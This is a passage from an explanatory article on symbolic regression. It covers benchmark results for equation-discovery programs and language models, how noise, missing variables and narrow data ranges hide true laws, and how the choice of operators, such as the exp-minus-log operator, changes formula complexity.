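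| *LLM-SRBench*, probably LSR-Transform | 2025 | None | 31.5% | Equivalent formula |
| LSR-Transform with names, 机器之心 | 2026 | None | 93.7% (SRHarness) | Equivalent formula |
| LSR-Transform without names, 机器之心 | 2026 | None | 73.0% (SRHarness) | Equivalent formula |
| LSR-Synth, Li and colleagues | 2026 | None | 12.7% (HarnessSR) | Equivalent formula, as judged by a language model |
| *ERBench* | 2026 | None | 29% (PySR) | As SRBench, checked numerically |

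The two SRHarness rows are directly comparable because only the names and background changed. The rise from 31.5% to 93.7% on LSR-Transform reflects newer language models as well as better search, so it doesn't measure the value of SRHarness alone. The fall from 100% to 53% for AI Feynman reflects changes in both the rules and the program version. Song and colleagues' 71.7% isn't comparable with SRBench's 53%, because their language models had information about what the variables were. The rates for *ERBench*, LSR-Synth and the 12 small datasets come from different kinds of equation, so ranking programs across those rows would be meaningless.

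## How accurate are small formulas on real-world data?

When there is no known law to recover, testers judge a formula by its accuracy and size. They usually compare it with a tree ensemble, a model that combines many decision trees, because tree ensembles predict well on tabular data. A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions (is the patient over 60?) and predicts the average outcome of each case's group. A random forest averages many trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A forest of 300 trees with 50 nodes each has 15,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read as a formula.

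### SRBench's black-box track

In 2021, La Cava and colleagues ran SRBench's 14 programs and seven other machine-learning methods on 122 black-box datasets. The seven included random forests, two gradient-boosting programs (XGBoost and LightGBM), a neural network and linear regression. They fitted each method to three quarters of a dataset's rows, measured R² on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different random splits.

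On average across these datasets, Operon made significantly more accurate predictions than any other method. Symbolic regression programs took the first four places, with XGBoost fifth, LightGBM sixth and random forests ninth. Operon and three of the other leading programs also produced formulas 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the tree ensembles.

Making the formulas even smaller reduced accuracy. Operon, GP-GOMEA and DSR were the three programs on the accuracy–size front. GP-GOMEA's formulas were smaller than Operon's, and it came seventh on accuracy. DSR produced some of the smallest formulas and came fifteenth, a few places above linear regression. However, La Cava and colleagues drew this front from each method's ranks rather than its R² values, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a user gives up. Two methods six places apart might differ by 0.01 in R² or by 0.2.

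### One family of synthetic data

Only 46 of the 122 datasets contained real-world observations. The other 76 were generated by computer, many of them from a set of problems based on work by the statistician Jerome Friedman. These problems vary in their noise and in how their variables interact, but all use the same kind of nonlinear function. Aldeia and colleagues report that the Friedman problems made up half of the black-box track and biased its results.

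La Cava and colleagues had examined the Friedman problems separately. The leading methods differed most on these problems and performed more similarly on the rest. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method for fitting smooth curves, did badly on the Friedman problems but very well on the other datasets. On one cluster of real-world datasets, linear models did well and Operon was mediocre. Most of the rankings changed only a little between groups, so the 2021 results still have some value, but Operon's lead depends partly on how many Friedman problems the collection contained. Programs that search for functions may also have an advantage on the Friedman problems because the data came from functions.

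### The 2025 redesign

Aldeia and colleagues cut the track to 12 datasets. They dropped any dataset on which every method, or linear regression alone, had an R² above 0.99. They then grouped the rest into 12 clusters by number of rows, number of variables and the earlier methods' scores, and kept the dataset nearest the centre of each. Three of the 12 are still Friedman problems, the most their rules allowed. As in their test on known laws, they ran each of the 25 programs 30 times per dataset, with up to six hours to tune its settings and one hour to train.

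A program's overall score is in effect the average, across datasets, of the best R² it reached in 30 runs, with negative values counted as zero. A program whose best run reached 0.9 on half the datasets and 0.4 on the other half would score 0.65. Aldeia and colleagues call this an optimistic view. The best run is chosen using the held-out data, which a user with a new problem can't do. The smallest dataset, on crime in the United States, has 47 rows. The held-out quarter is only about 12 rows, so one good result in 30 could easily be luck.

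Three genetic programming systems, Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD, had some of the highest scores. Most of the leading programs fit their constants separately. But no program did exceptionally well on every dataset, and some with poor overall scores had the best result on a particular one. The new edition tests only symbolic regression programs, 25 in all, so it doesn't update the comparison with tree ensembles.

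The results pages on Cava Lab's *SRBench* website still show the 2021 rankings, but the lab advises researchers to use the 2025 results when choosing programs to compare against.

### The best possible formula at each size

Comparing programs with each other shows which one found the most accurate formula, but not whether a better formula of the same length exists. In *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms*, Fong and Motani (2025) tried every formula up to a fixed size on 34 SRBench datasets and recorded the highest R² at each length. Developers can use these results to see how far a program's formula falls short of the best one of the same length.

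The quality of such a front depends on how well the constants in its formulas are fitted. Wang and colleagues found that common fitting methods often fail, but Fong and Motani tried eight methods and got very similar results with all of them, probably because short formulas have few constants.

On the 32 measurements of the universe's expansion described earlier, PySR found the best formula at every size up to six nodes but improved little after that, according to *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*. The standard formula, the Friedmann equation, has seven nodes if we count 1 + z as one variable, so PySR began to fall short at about that size. This is a single dataset with a single input, and a search with more time or better settings might have done better.

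### Is a smaller formula easier to read?

The accuracy–size front uses size as a proxy for readability, but a longer formula can be easier to understand. In *SRBench++*, de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues compare f(g(h(x))), which has four nodes, with f(x) + g(x)·h(x), which has eight. You can look at each function in the longer formula separately, whereas in the shorter one you have to follow x through all three.

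A 2022 competition included a person's judgement in its scoring. The programs had to predict COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state two weeks ahead, using data from the previous two weeks. An infectious-disease expert, one of the paper's authors, then rated her agreement with the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5. The final score was the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust, which is low if any one of them is low. uDSR came first with 5.75, QLattice second with 5.21 and PySR sixth with 4.17. One of uDSR's formulas, for deaths, was a weighted sum of a few variables plus one product of two variables.

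This is weak evidence about readability. Only one expert rated the formulas, and her screen showed each formula's accuracy and simplicity scores as she did so. The published ranking combines the three measures, so we can't tell from it whether she trusted short formulas more. Trust is also different from understanding. De Franca and colleagues add that she had to work out what "interpretable" meant to her while comparing many formulas, with no practical way to compare every pair.

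Two of the competition's artificial tasks show how a short formula can mislead its reader. In the first, ten of the 20 variables were irrelevant. The formula with the best combined score for accuracy, simplicity and avoiding irrelevant variables came from PySR:

7.1x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.27x₆²x₇

The formula is easy to read, but it includes two variables that are unrelated to the outcome, x₂ and x₆, and omits seven of the ten that matter.

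In the hardest version of the second task, the true formula was a sum of five products, such as 0.23x₃x₄x₅. The data also included a column for each product, with noise added. PySR's best formula used three of these noisy columns in place of the products. Writing a noisy column such as x₁₀ takes one node, while writing 0.23x₃x₄x₅ takes seven, so a search that penalizes every node can favor the noisy column.

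### Competing with published formulas

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) test whether a program can find better formulas than the ones scientists already have. Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, contains 118 problems from six disciplines. They drew on 381 papers, 291 candidate laws and about 8 million data points, and gave priority to active research topics where the published formulas left room for improvement.

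In SciLaws-Real, one half of the benchmark, a language model gets a description of each problem and part of the data. It has up to 30 turns to analyse the data in Python and submit a formula. In 52 of the problems, one formula has to work for several groups. One of these problems concerns how crystals bend light of different wavelengths. The model gets data on 11 materials, and its formula is tested on three others. The formula has to keep the same form for every material, but some of its constants can change.

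The fit score compares the formula with the best published one on held-out data. For problems measured by an error, it is

score = 1 − ½ × (error of the new formula / error of the best published formula)

with negative scores raised to zero. Matching the published formula earns 0.5, halving its error earns 0.75 and doubling its error earns 0. Problems measured by R² use an equivalent scale. A model that fails to submit a working formula gets 0.

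These are the averages for eight of the 14 language models, as percentages. The last two columns are explained below.

| | Fit | Validity | Hidden law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.33 | 82.91 | 72.46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.11 | 81.84 | 58.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.87 | 80.77 | 58.69 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.36 | 78.71 | 47.67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.08 | 74.63 | 50.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 43.96 | 81.30 | 49.79 |
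| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.11 | 80.94 | 48.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.59 | 56.02 | 33.47 |

Only GPT-6 and GPT-5.5 averaged above 50% on fit. The gap between them is 1.22 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.47 to 3.96, so it could be due to chance.

A model can average below 50% even if it beat the published formula on most problems. Doubling the error loses half a point and halving it gains only a quarter, so a few large failures can outweigh many modest improvements. The standard is also slightly harder to beat than the one a scientist would face, because Huang and colleagues picked the best published formula by its performance on the held-out data. They didn't run PySR or any other conventional program, so we don't know whether the language models did better than a search that uses less computation would have.

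### Fit and scientific validity

On one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Huang and colleagues therefore used the literature to write a checklist for each problem. An item might require the output to never be negative, to rise with a certain input or to approach a known limit. A formula's validity score is the share of items it satisfies. The score drops to zero if the formula hides a lookup table or too many fitted constants, which happened on 0.8% of problems for GPT-6 and 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

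The grader, GPT-5.4-mini, can run code to check a formula's behaviour. On a sample of 135 items, it agreed with the majority verdict of five experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

Huang and colleagues tested whether fit predicts validity by comparing 9,279 pairs of models, each pair with different fit scores on the same problem. The model with the better fit also had the higher validity in 53.6% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 66.4% when the fit scores differed by at least 0.4. They counted ties in validity as half an agreement, so frequent ties would bring the figure close to 50% even if fit were a good guide in the other pairs. Still, a better fit doesn't reliably identify the more valid of two formulas for the same data. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranked 12th of the 14 models on fit but fourth on validity.

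### Finding a law that nobody has published

The other half of the benchmark, SciLaws-Parallel, replaces the real data with a simulator that runs on a hidden formula, so there is a true law to recover. To make each hidden formula, Huang and colleagues had several AI agents propose changes to a published formula and kept a variant that was simple and physically plausible. In one earthquake problem, they added a term for the energy the ground absorbs as the shaking travels. They fitted the constants to the real data and took the noise from the real data's residuals, scaling it down where it would have made up more than about a tenth of the variation.

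The model starts with no data and has to decide what to measure. It can make up to ten rounds of queries, which together give it about as many different points as the real training data contained. The score depends on the form of the submitted formula rather than its predictions:

- 0.25 for the relevant variables or trends
- 0.5 for the published formula
- 0.75 for the published formula with most of the added terms
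- 1 for the complete hidden law

A model that has memorized the published formula can therefore score 50% without discovering anything, and many of the models scored close to that. GPT-6 scored 72.46%, which was 14.19 points above GPT-5.5, with a confidence interval from 8.90 to 19.70. It recovered the complete law on 42% of the problems, while GPT-4o-mini recovered it on none. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all 14 models found the published form but missed the added structure.

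Models with a better average fit on real data also tended to recover more of the hidden laws (a correlation of 0.83 across models). Across individual problems, however, GPT-6's fit on real data was almost unrelated to how much of the hidden law it recovered (a correlation of 0.06). GPT-5.5 beat the published formula for atmospheric carbon dioxide but recovered only the general trend in the matching simulator. On the crystal problem, it recovered the whole hidden law but did worse than the published formula on real data.

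### What the models remembered

Huang and colleagues also tested how many of the published formulas the models had memorized. They gave each model only a description of the input and output variables and had it write the formula five times. A formula counted as memorized if at least three attempts matched it. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were memorized by all 14 models and 46 by none. Claude Opus 5.5 had memorized the most, at 44.1%.

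On real data, the models beat the published formula more often when they didn't remember it. On average, they beat it on 36% of the problems where no model remembered the formula and 12% of those where every model did. For GPT-6, the figures were 59% and 36%. One explanation is that a model that remembers a formula submits it without searching for a better one. For example, GPT-5.5 reproduced the standard formula for gravity at different latitudes and tied with it. For the efficiency of industrial chillers, where no model remembered the formula, it fitted a new one and scored 0.81. Another explanation is that formulas become famous partly because they are hard to improve on, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

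In the simulator, remembering a problem helped the models only with the published part of the law. They recovered the published form on 92% of the problems that all of them remembered and 61% of those that none did. They recovered the complete hidden law on 12% to 13% of the problems in both groups.

### Better formulas than the ones submitted

Some of the lower-scoring models found good formulas and then submitted worse ones. Huang and colleagues took the formulas that each model had tried on the 66 single-group problems and scored them on the held-out data. Several models had similar scores for their best attempts but quite different scores for their final answers. GPT-5.4-mini's best formula beat its submission by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the model can't see the held-out data and the best of many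 attempts is partly lucky.

Making more attempts didn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini 20 times on every SciLaws-Real problem and had the same model choose among its own answers. Going from five attempts to 20 raised the best available fit by 4.5 points and the best available validity by 5.3, but the chosen answers improved by less than 2 points on either measure. When the model chose from five formulas, 60% of the time it passed over one that was better on fit, validity or both, and worse on neither.

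## Why does equation discovery fail on noisy and complicated systems?

On noisy or complicated systems, the true formula can score worse than a wrong one, even when a program has found it and fitted its constants perfectly. Sometimes no short formula describes the recorded variables. These problems are more basic than a language model finding a good formula but submitting a worse one.

### How noise hides the true formula

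*Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much noise it takes for a trivial formula, such as a constant, to have a shorter description length than the true one. Description length combines the length of the formula with a measure of how poorly it fits the data. The true formula is longer but fits better. Noise shrinks its advantage in fit without changing the difference in length, so with enough noise the trivial formula has the shorter total.

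Suppose there are N data points, the noise has standard deviation s, and the true formula's values have variance V over the range of the data. On average, the true formula's better fit saves

(N/2) · log(1 + V/s²)

in natural-log units. Against this, the true formula costs an extra

C + ((k − 1)/2) · log N

where C is the extra length needed to state it and k is its number of constants (the trivial formula has one). Setting the two equal gives the noise level at which the true formula stops winning:

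s = √( V / (e^((2C + (k − 1)·log N)/N) − 1) )

With a lot of data, this is close to √(V·N / (2C + (k − 1)·log N)), so four times as much data allows roughly twice as much noise.

We can try this on Kepler's law and the six planets. The only constant is the exponent, so k = 1. The variance of the periods is 112.5, and with three symbols to choose from, the law's two extra nodes cost 2·log 3, or 2.2. The threshold is then 10.2 years. If the errors in the measured periods were larger than that, "every planet takes 7.5 years" would have a shorter description than Kepler's law. But T = a is as short as a constant and fits better, and it overtakes Kepler's law at only 6.4 years. The threshold is therefore an upper limit, because other wrong formulas can win earlier. (Six points are too few for the approximations to be accurate, so these figures only illustrate the argument.)

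Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues tested the argument with the Bayesian search described earlier. They took a formula with two inputs, generated 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level, and checked whether any other formula had a shorter description than the true one. Below a noise level of about 0.6, none did. Above that, another formula had a shorter description on some datasets, and above 2, this happened on nearly all of them. Above 3, most of the formulas the search visited were constants or equally trivial. The threshold rose with more data, as the equation predicts.

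They conclude that beyond this point no method can identify the true formula. That holds for a method that has only the data and starts with the same prior. Someone who knows the units, or knows that one variable is an angle, has a prior that gives the true formula a shorter description, which lowers C and raises the threshold. This may partly explain why IdeaSearchFitter, whose language models saw the variables' names and units, performed so well with 10% noise.

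You can't tell from held-out data which side of the noise threshold you are on. At low noise, the selected formula is correct, and its prediction errors come only from the noise. At high noise, the selected formula is wrong, but its own errors are so small compared with the noise that it predicts almost as well as the correct one would. Predictions were noticeably worse than necessary only near the threshold.

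### Twelve programs on cosmology data

Thing and Koksbang (2024), in *cp3-bench*, ran 12 symbolic regression programs on 28 datasets from cosmology and astroparticle physics. For the 17 datasets with a known true formula, the programs found it in only 26 of 204 program-dataset pairs, even counting answers with the right form but inaccurate constants. For the other 11 datasets, no program found a formula that remained accurate outside the range of the data.

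One of the known formulas was the Friedmann equation for the expansion of the universe, with its constants filled in:

H = 0.0716·√(0.3(1 + z)³ + 0.7)

H is the expansion rate and z is the redshift. The programs had 1,000 points with redshifts from 0.1 to 2. Without noise, only uDSR found the formula. It has an advantage here because the formula is the square root of a polynomial, and uDSR can write a whole polynomial as one token. With 10% noise, none of the programs found the formula.

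A better search might not have helped with the noisy version. The curve H = 0.0714·e^(0.556z) stays within about 2% of the true one over this range. With 10% noise and 1,000 points, its worse fit adds only about 8 bits to the description length. It also has four fewer nodes than the Friedmann equation, which saves 12 bits if each node takes 3 bits, so the wrong formula has the shorter description. With 1% noise, its worse fit would add more than 550 bits, and the Friedmann equation would have a much shorter description.

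Programs can recover other formulas from noisier data. Seven programs found the standard formula for the density of dark matter around a galaxy, 1/(r(1 + r)²), from noiseless data. A few found it with 1% noise, and PySR found it with 10%.

Thing and Koksbang had tuned every program beforehand on a separate set of standard problems. Operon was one of the two best programs on those, but it got no cosmology formula even nearly right. PySR did best on the cosmology formulas, with six. Thing and Koksbang advise researchers to compare several programs on data like their own, since a good score on standard problems is a poor guide to how a program will do elsewhere.

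### Missing and awkward variables

Leaving out a variable can do more damage than noise. Take a simple model of prey, x, and predators, y:

dx/dt = x − xy
dy/dt = xy − y

Suppose we count the prey, x, but not the predators, y. When x = 2, the number of prey rises at a rate of 1 if y = 0.5 and falls at a rate of 1 if y = 1.5, so no formula for dx/dt that uses only x can be right, however long it is.

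There is still a law for x alone if we include its second derivative. Solving the first equation for y and substituting the result into the second gives

d²x/dt² = (dx/dt)²/x − (x − dx/dt)(x − 1)

The right-hand side has 13 nodes, compared with five for the original dx/dt. It contains a division, so SINDy couldn't find it with a polynomial library. It also needs a second derivative, which is even harder to estimate from noisy data than the first.

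This works only because the predators respond to the prey. A missing variable that changes independently, such as the weather, behaves like noise that can't be reduced by measuring x more precisely.

Even when nothing is missing, the choice of variables matters. One of Thing and Koksbang's quantities was redshift drift, the very slow change in a distant object's redshift as the universe expands. In terms of redshift and expansion rate, it is

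drift = 0.0716(1 + z) − H

and eight of the 12 programs found this. In a second version of the same data, they replaced H with ω, a number that describes what the model universe is made of. The formula became

drift = 0.0716·[(1 + z) − (1 + z)^(3(1 + ω)/2)]

and only a program called QLattice found it. The autoencoders described earlier try to learn convenient coordinates automatically, but here a person who knew to record H had already made the problem much easier.

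### Several laws in one dataset

Some systems follow different laws under different conditions. A liquid on a hot surface boils in separate bubbles. On a much hotter surface, a film of vapour forms under the liquid, and the heat flow through it follows a different law. A single formula for both cases has to contain the two laws and something that switches between them. If each law has five operators, the combined formula needs at least 11. By the count used earlier, there are about 10¹⁷ trees to search for the combined formula, compared with 31 million for each law separately. A search that can't reach a formula that long will return a compromise between the two laws.

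Bian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Law Ecology*, look for several formulas instead. Their program works as follows:

1. It searches the whole dataset, then each condition separately, then each region separately.
2. It keeps the best formulas that differ in structure, and chooses how many to keep with a criterion that penalises extra formulas.
3. It measures how well each formula fits in each part of the data, and gives better-fitting formulas more weight there.
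4. It fits further formulas to describe how the weights change with the conditions, and uses these to predict new conditions with a weighted average.

They report errors 67% to 72% lower than those of single-equation methods. Their own results are more mixed:

| | Error with several laws | Error with one formula | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched rubbers (MPa) | 0.613 | 1.850 | 67% |
| Boiling (kW/m²) | 25.82 | 61.45 | 58% |
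| Evaporating droplets (°C) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 14% |
| Gravity in galaxies | | | 2.8% |

The 72% figure comes from the rubber data, but it compares the method with gradient boosting, which isn't a single equation. For boiling, the paper reports a 67% improvement over a fifth-degree polynomial, but its two error figures give 58%. Gradient boosting did better than the paper's method on boiling, with an error of 20.64.

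The rubber result is still good. The data contain 45 stretching curves for five materials at three speeds, and the program had to predict stretching at a speed it had never seen. Human knowledge also clearly helped with the boiling data. Bian and colleagues reduced the error from 32.21 to 25.82 by requiring that the weight of the vapour-film formula never fall as the surface got hotter.

The evidence that each system has three mechanisms is much weaker. In the three formulas for rubber, stress is proportional to strain raised to the power 0.81, 0.5 or 1, apart from an added constant in the second. Bian and colleagues reject PySR as their search engine partly because most of its best formulas were power laws that differed only in their exponents, but the same is nearly true of their own three formulas.

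The weights don't show how many mechanisms are at work either. A formula's weight is its R² divided by the sum of all three R² values. If the three formulas fit one region with R² values of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, their weights are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Bian and colleagues would read this as three mechanisms in balance, but a single mechanism would give the same weights if three similar curves all fitted it.

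For galaxies, they argue that three laws of gravity coexist, because the errors of the usual single curve depend on how much gas a galaxy contains. A missing variable could equally explain this pattern. The single curve doesn't have gas content as an input, and a single formula that did might remove the pattern. They also ran all their experiments with one random seed, so we don't know how often other seeds would produce the same three formulas.

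### Narrow ranges and many good fits

The exponential curve for the expansion of the universe is within 2% of the true rate up to a redshift of 2, but gives almost twice the true rate at a redshift of 5. As with relativity at low speeds, data from a narrow range are not enough to identify the formula that stays accurate further out.

The formula with the lowest error within the range of the data can even be the wrong one to choose. One of Thing and Koksbang's datasets describes how clumps of matter might affect the average expansion of the universe, for redshifts from 0.1 to 1. The formulas with the lowest errors came from ITEA and uDSR, and both were far off by a redshift of 5. The formula from a program called Genetic Engine had a mean squared error about ten million times larger within the range, but it stayed within 2% of the true values up to a redshift of 5, and QLattice's formula stayed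 within 0.8%. Neither was the true law, since by a redshift of 10 their errors grew to more than 10% and 8%.

Repeating a search can show how loosely the data determine the formula. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (Cox, Grundler and Li, 2026) used PySR to approximate a slow simulation of collisions between heavy atomic nuclei. The formulas had only two inputs, and on most of the datasets PySR and a neural network both averaged an R² above 0.98. On one dataset with 90 simulations, the neural network averaged 0.97 with little variation, while PySR's R² ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 over five runs. Formulas with quite different structures often fitted about equally well.

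Cox and colleagues therefore needed rules for choosing among 25 runs. They rejected formulas that became infinite within the range of the data. Among formulas of similar accuracy and size, they chose the one whose surface looked most like the neural network's. If several were still about equally good, they preferred the one that appeared most consistently across runs. These rules are sensible for choosing a fast substitute for a simulation, but they don't identify a law. When Cox and colleagues worked backwards from two measurements of the outgoing protons to a property of the collision, the formula selected for that same dataset left out one of the measurements. When one measurement rose, the other nearly always fell, so the second added little. The formula would fail wherever that relationship didn't hold.

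Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026), in *Complex Equation Learner*, test formulas on inputs entirely outside the training range. They argue that a flexible curve can do well between known points but usually fails beyond them, while the true formula stays accurate. With real measurements, you can do something similar by holding out the largest and smallest values instead of a random quarter of the rows. This test is harder, but a formula that passes it could still fail further out.

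### Many inputs

Each extra input adds a symbol that can go at any tip of the tree. Here is the number of trees with five operators, using the same four operators as before and allowing one constant:

| Inputs | Trees | Time at a million trees a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 million | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 76 billion | 21 hours |
| 24 | 10.5 trillion | 4 months |

In sparse regression, the library of candidate terms grows too. With 24 inputs, it has 25 terms if it includes only a constant and the inputs themselves, 325 with products of two inputs added, and 2,925 with products of three added as well. Thing and Koksbang found that programs already struggled with more than about two inputs.

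One remedy is to drop some inputs before the search, but this can remove a variable the equation needs. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, used neural networks to choose among 24 candidate inputs. They trained a network on each input alone and kept the best one, then tried adding each of the others and kept the best pair, and so on. Choosing three inputs this way takes 69 networks, while testing every set of three would take 2,024. The stepwise method can miss inputs that are useful only together.

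The first five inputs it chose were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature, and the rate at which humidity changes with height. A network using only these five had an R² above 0.95, which means little information was missing. Grundner and colleagues gave the same five to PySR.

### An equation for cloud cover

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells typically 50 to 100 kilometres wide. Most clouds are smaller than that, so the models need a formula for how much of each cell is covered by cloud. Grundner and colleagues took their data from two 40-day simulations of the whole atmosphere with cells about 2.5 kilometres wide, and averaged the results over cells of about 80 kilometres. This gave them hundreds of millions of samples with no instrument error, which avoided the noise problem almost entirely.

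They also supplied part of the answer. A cell with no cloud water or ice has no cloud, so they set

cloud cover = 0 if the cell contains no cloud water or ice
cloud cover = 100·f otherwise, limited to between 0 and 100%

and left only f to the search. This turns a problem with two regimes into a problem with one.

The searches with PySR and GP-GOMEA produced about 600 formulas. Grundner and colleagues kept those that had an R² above 0.9, that they could interpret, and that met most of seven physical requirements. For example, cloud cover should not fall when humidity rises, and should not rise when temperature rises. The simulation data didn't always follow these rules. When the researchers divided it into groups of similar cells, the humidity rule held in every group, but the rules for temperature, cloud water and cloud ice held in an average of about 76% of the groups.

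The equation they selected came from PySR and has 11 fitted constants. Its R² is 0.94, which they describe as comparable to a neural network's. Its typical error is about 10 percentage points of cloud cover, compared with 5.5 for their best network, which used all 24 inputs. The older Xu–Randall scheme has only two constants but was less accurate. After tuning, it made cloud cover roughly equal to relative humidity raised to the power 0.9 in any cell with cloud water or ice.

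The equation did better than the more accurate networks when the data changed. Grundner and colleagues applied it to ERA5, a record of past weather that combines a forecasting model with observations. Cloud ice in ERA5 reaches values twice as high as in the simulations, so this partly tested the equation outside its training range. After they refitted its constants, the equation transferred to ERA5 better than the other leading schemes they had tested. Refitting needed few samples because there were only 11 constants to adjust.

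## How much does the discovered equation depend on the allowed operators?

People chose the operators that PySR used to build its cloud cover equation, as they did for the other formulas so far. Kepler's law, T = a^1.5, has three nodes if the allowed operators include powers. If they include multiplication and square roots instead, the law is a·√a, which has four nodes. If they are only +, −, × and ÷, no formula of any size expresses the law exactly.

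### One operator for a whole calculator

Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, took this dependence to an extreme. He listed 36 constants, variables, functions and operations found on a scientific calculator, removed them one at a time, and checked whether the rest could still rebuild the full list. He eventually got down to the constant 1 and a single operator:

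E(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y)

Because ln(1) = 0, E(x, 1) is exp(x). The logarithm takes three steps:

E(1, x) = e − ln(x)
E(E(1, x), 1) = exp(e − ln(x)) = e^e / x
E(1, E(E(1, x), 1)) = e − (e − ln(x)) = ln(x)

The Endeavour's *Mathematical minimalism* (2026), a blog post, gives the next steps. Subtraction is E(ln(x), exp(y)), and multiplication is exp(ln(x) + ln(y)). These are the smallest versions that Odrzywołek's searches found:

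| | Nodes in an ordinary library | Nodes using only E and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(x) | 2 | 3 |
| ln(x) | 2 | 7 |
| exp(x) − ln(y) | 5 | 3 |
| x − y | 3 | 11 |
| x × y | 3 | 17 |
| x + y | 3 | 19 |
| x^y | 3 | 25 |
| π | 1 | more than 53 |

The choice of operators changes how expressions rank by complexity, as well as their sizes. x × y is simpler than exp(x) − ln(y) in an ordinary library, but far more complicated when written with E. Kepler's law grows from three nodes to 25 when written with E, even if we allow 1.5 as a constant.

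The word "all" in Odrzywołek's title drew objections. Smith, in *Not all elementary functions can be expressed with exp-minus-log*, points out that mathematicians usually count the roots of polynomials as elementary functions. If you gradually change a polynomial's coefficients and then return them to their starting values, the roots may swap places. For any formula built from E, the possible swaps form a solvable group. The five roots of a general fifth-degree equation can swap in every possible way, and the group of all those swaps isn't solvable, so no formula built from E can give the roots.

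Smith accepts the result for the 36 items on Odrzywołek's list. Odrzywołek's follow-up, *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026), replies that most scientists use "elementary" to mean calculator functions. Carney (2026) explains in *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log* that, starting from 1, E can produce exactly the numbers that exp, log and subtraction can. This limit matters little for symbolic regression, since ordinary libraries don't contain general polynomial roots either.

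E isn't the only such operator. Stachowiak (2026), in *Algebraic structure behind Odrzywołek's EML operator*, gives a general method for building them by applying a function to one input and the function's inverse to the other, then combining the results with an operation like subtraction. Using division instead gives exp(x)/ln(y), which works with the constant e. Writing x/y takes 11 nodes with this operator, compared with 17 for E.

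Odrzywołek also describes an artificial operator, written ∗, that works like a lookup table. It encodes the first number together with the operation to perform, then performs that operation with the second number. Addition is ((−1) ∗ x) ∗ y and multiplication is ((−3) ∗ x) ∗ y, so each takes five nodes. By node count this is a much better library than E, but defining ∗ takes eight cases and an arctangent. Node counts leave out the complexity of the operators' definitions, so someone could define an operator K(a) = a^1.5 and write Kepler's law in two nodes.

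### The invariance theorem

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently showed in the 1960s that the choice of language can change description lengths only by a limited amount. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x in programming language A, and K_B(x) the same for language B. If both languages can express any computation, then

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

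where c is the same for every x. This result is the invariance theorem. To prove it, write an interpreter for B in language A, which takes c bits. Any program in B will then run in A with the interpreter placed in front of it. The same argument works in the other direction, usually with a different constant.

The theorem assumes that you can define something once and reuse it. An ordinary expression tree doesn't allow this, so each × adds 14 nodes when we rewrite it using E. A product of five variables grows from 9 nodes to 65.

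Allowing definitions solves that problem, but the constant is still large compared with the formulas. Defining × takes 17 nodes drawn from four symbols (E, 1, x and y), or 34 bits, while a whole ten-node formula drawn from eight symbols takes 30 bits. Many choices between formulas depend on smaller differences. With 10% noise, the exponential curve for the expansion of the universe beat the Friedmann equation by only about 4 bits.

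The library matters less when there are more data, because the number of bits needed to encode a wrong formula's misfit grows with the number of readings, while c stays fixed. More precise data have the same effect. The line T = 2.84a needs around 760,000 bits to encode its misfit to the six planets, so an extra 34 bits for Kepler's law would make no difference.

### A pendulum without a sine

A library that can't express the true formula is a more serious problem. In suitable units, the angle θ of a frictionless pendulum obeys

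d²θ/dt² = −sin(θ)

Suppose we measure exact accelerations for angles up to 30° either side of vertical, but allow only θ and θ³ as candidate terms. With θ in radians, the least-squares fit is

d²θ/dt² = −0.9999θ + 0.1641θ³

The Taylor series for −sin(θ) begins −θ + θ³/6, and 1/6 is 0.1667, so the regression has nearly recovered its first two terms. Within the measured range, the error is never more than about 0.00004, and a held-out test on similar angles would find nothing wrong. The formula does much worse on larger swings:

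| Angle | True acceleration | Terms up to θ³ | Terms up to θ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 90° | −1.000 | −0.934 | −1.004 |
| 170° | −0.174 | +1.321 | −0.510 |

At 170°, the cubic formula gives an acceleration in the wrong direction and more than seven times too large. Adding θ⁵ corrects the direction but still makes the acceleration nearly three times too large. The polynomials are also longer. They have 9 and 15 nodes, while a constant times sin(θ) has 4.

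Garmaev and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested SINDy with a polynomial library. On four polynomial formulas, SINDy's mean squared error was below 10⁻²⁷ even outside the training range. On a formula containing a logarithm, its error was 1.1 inside the range and about 1,700 outside it, while PySR's was below 0.0001 both inside and outside. Adding a logarithm to SINDy's library would help only if the constants inside the logarithm were already right, because SINDy can adjust a term's weight but not the constants within it.

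### A sine too many

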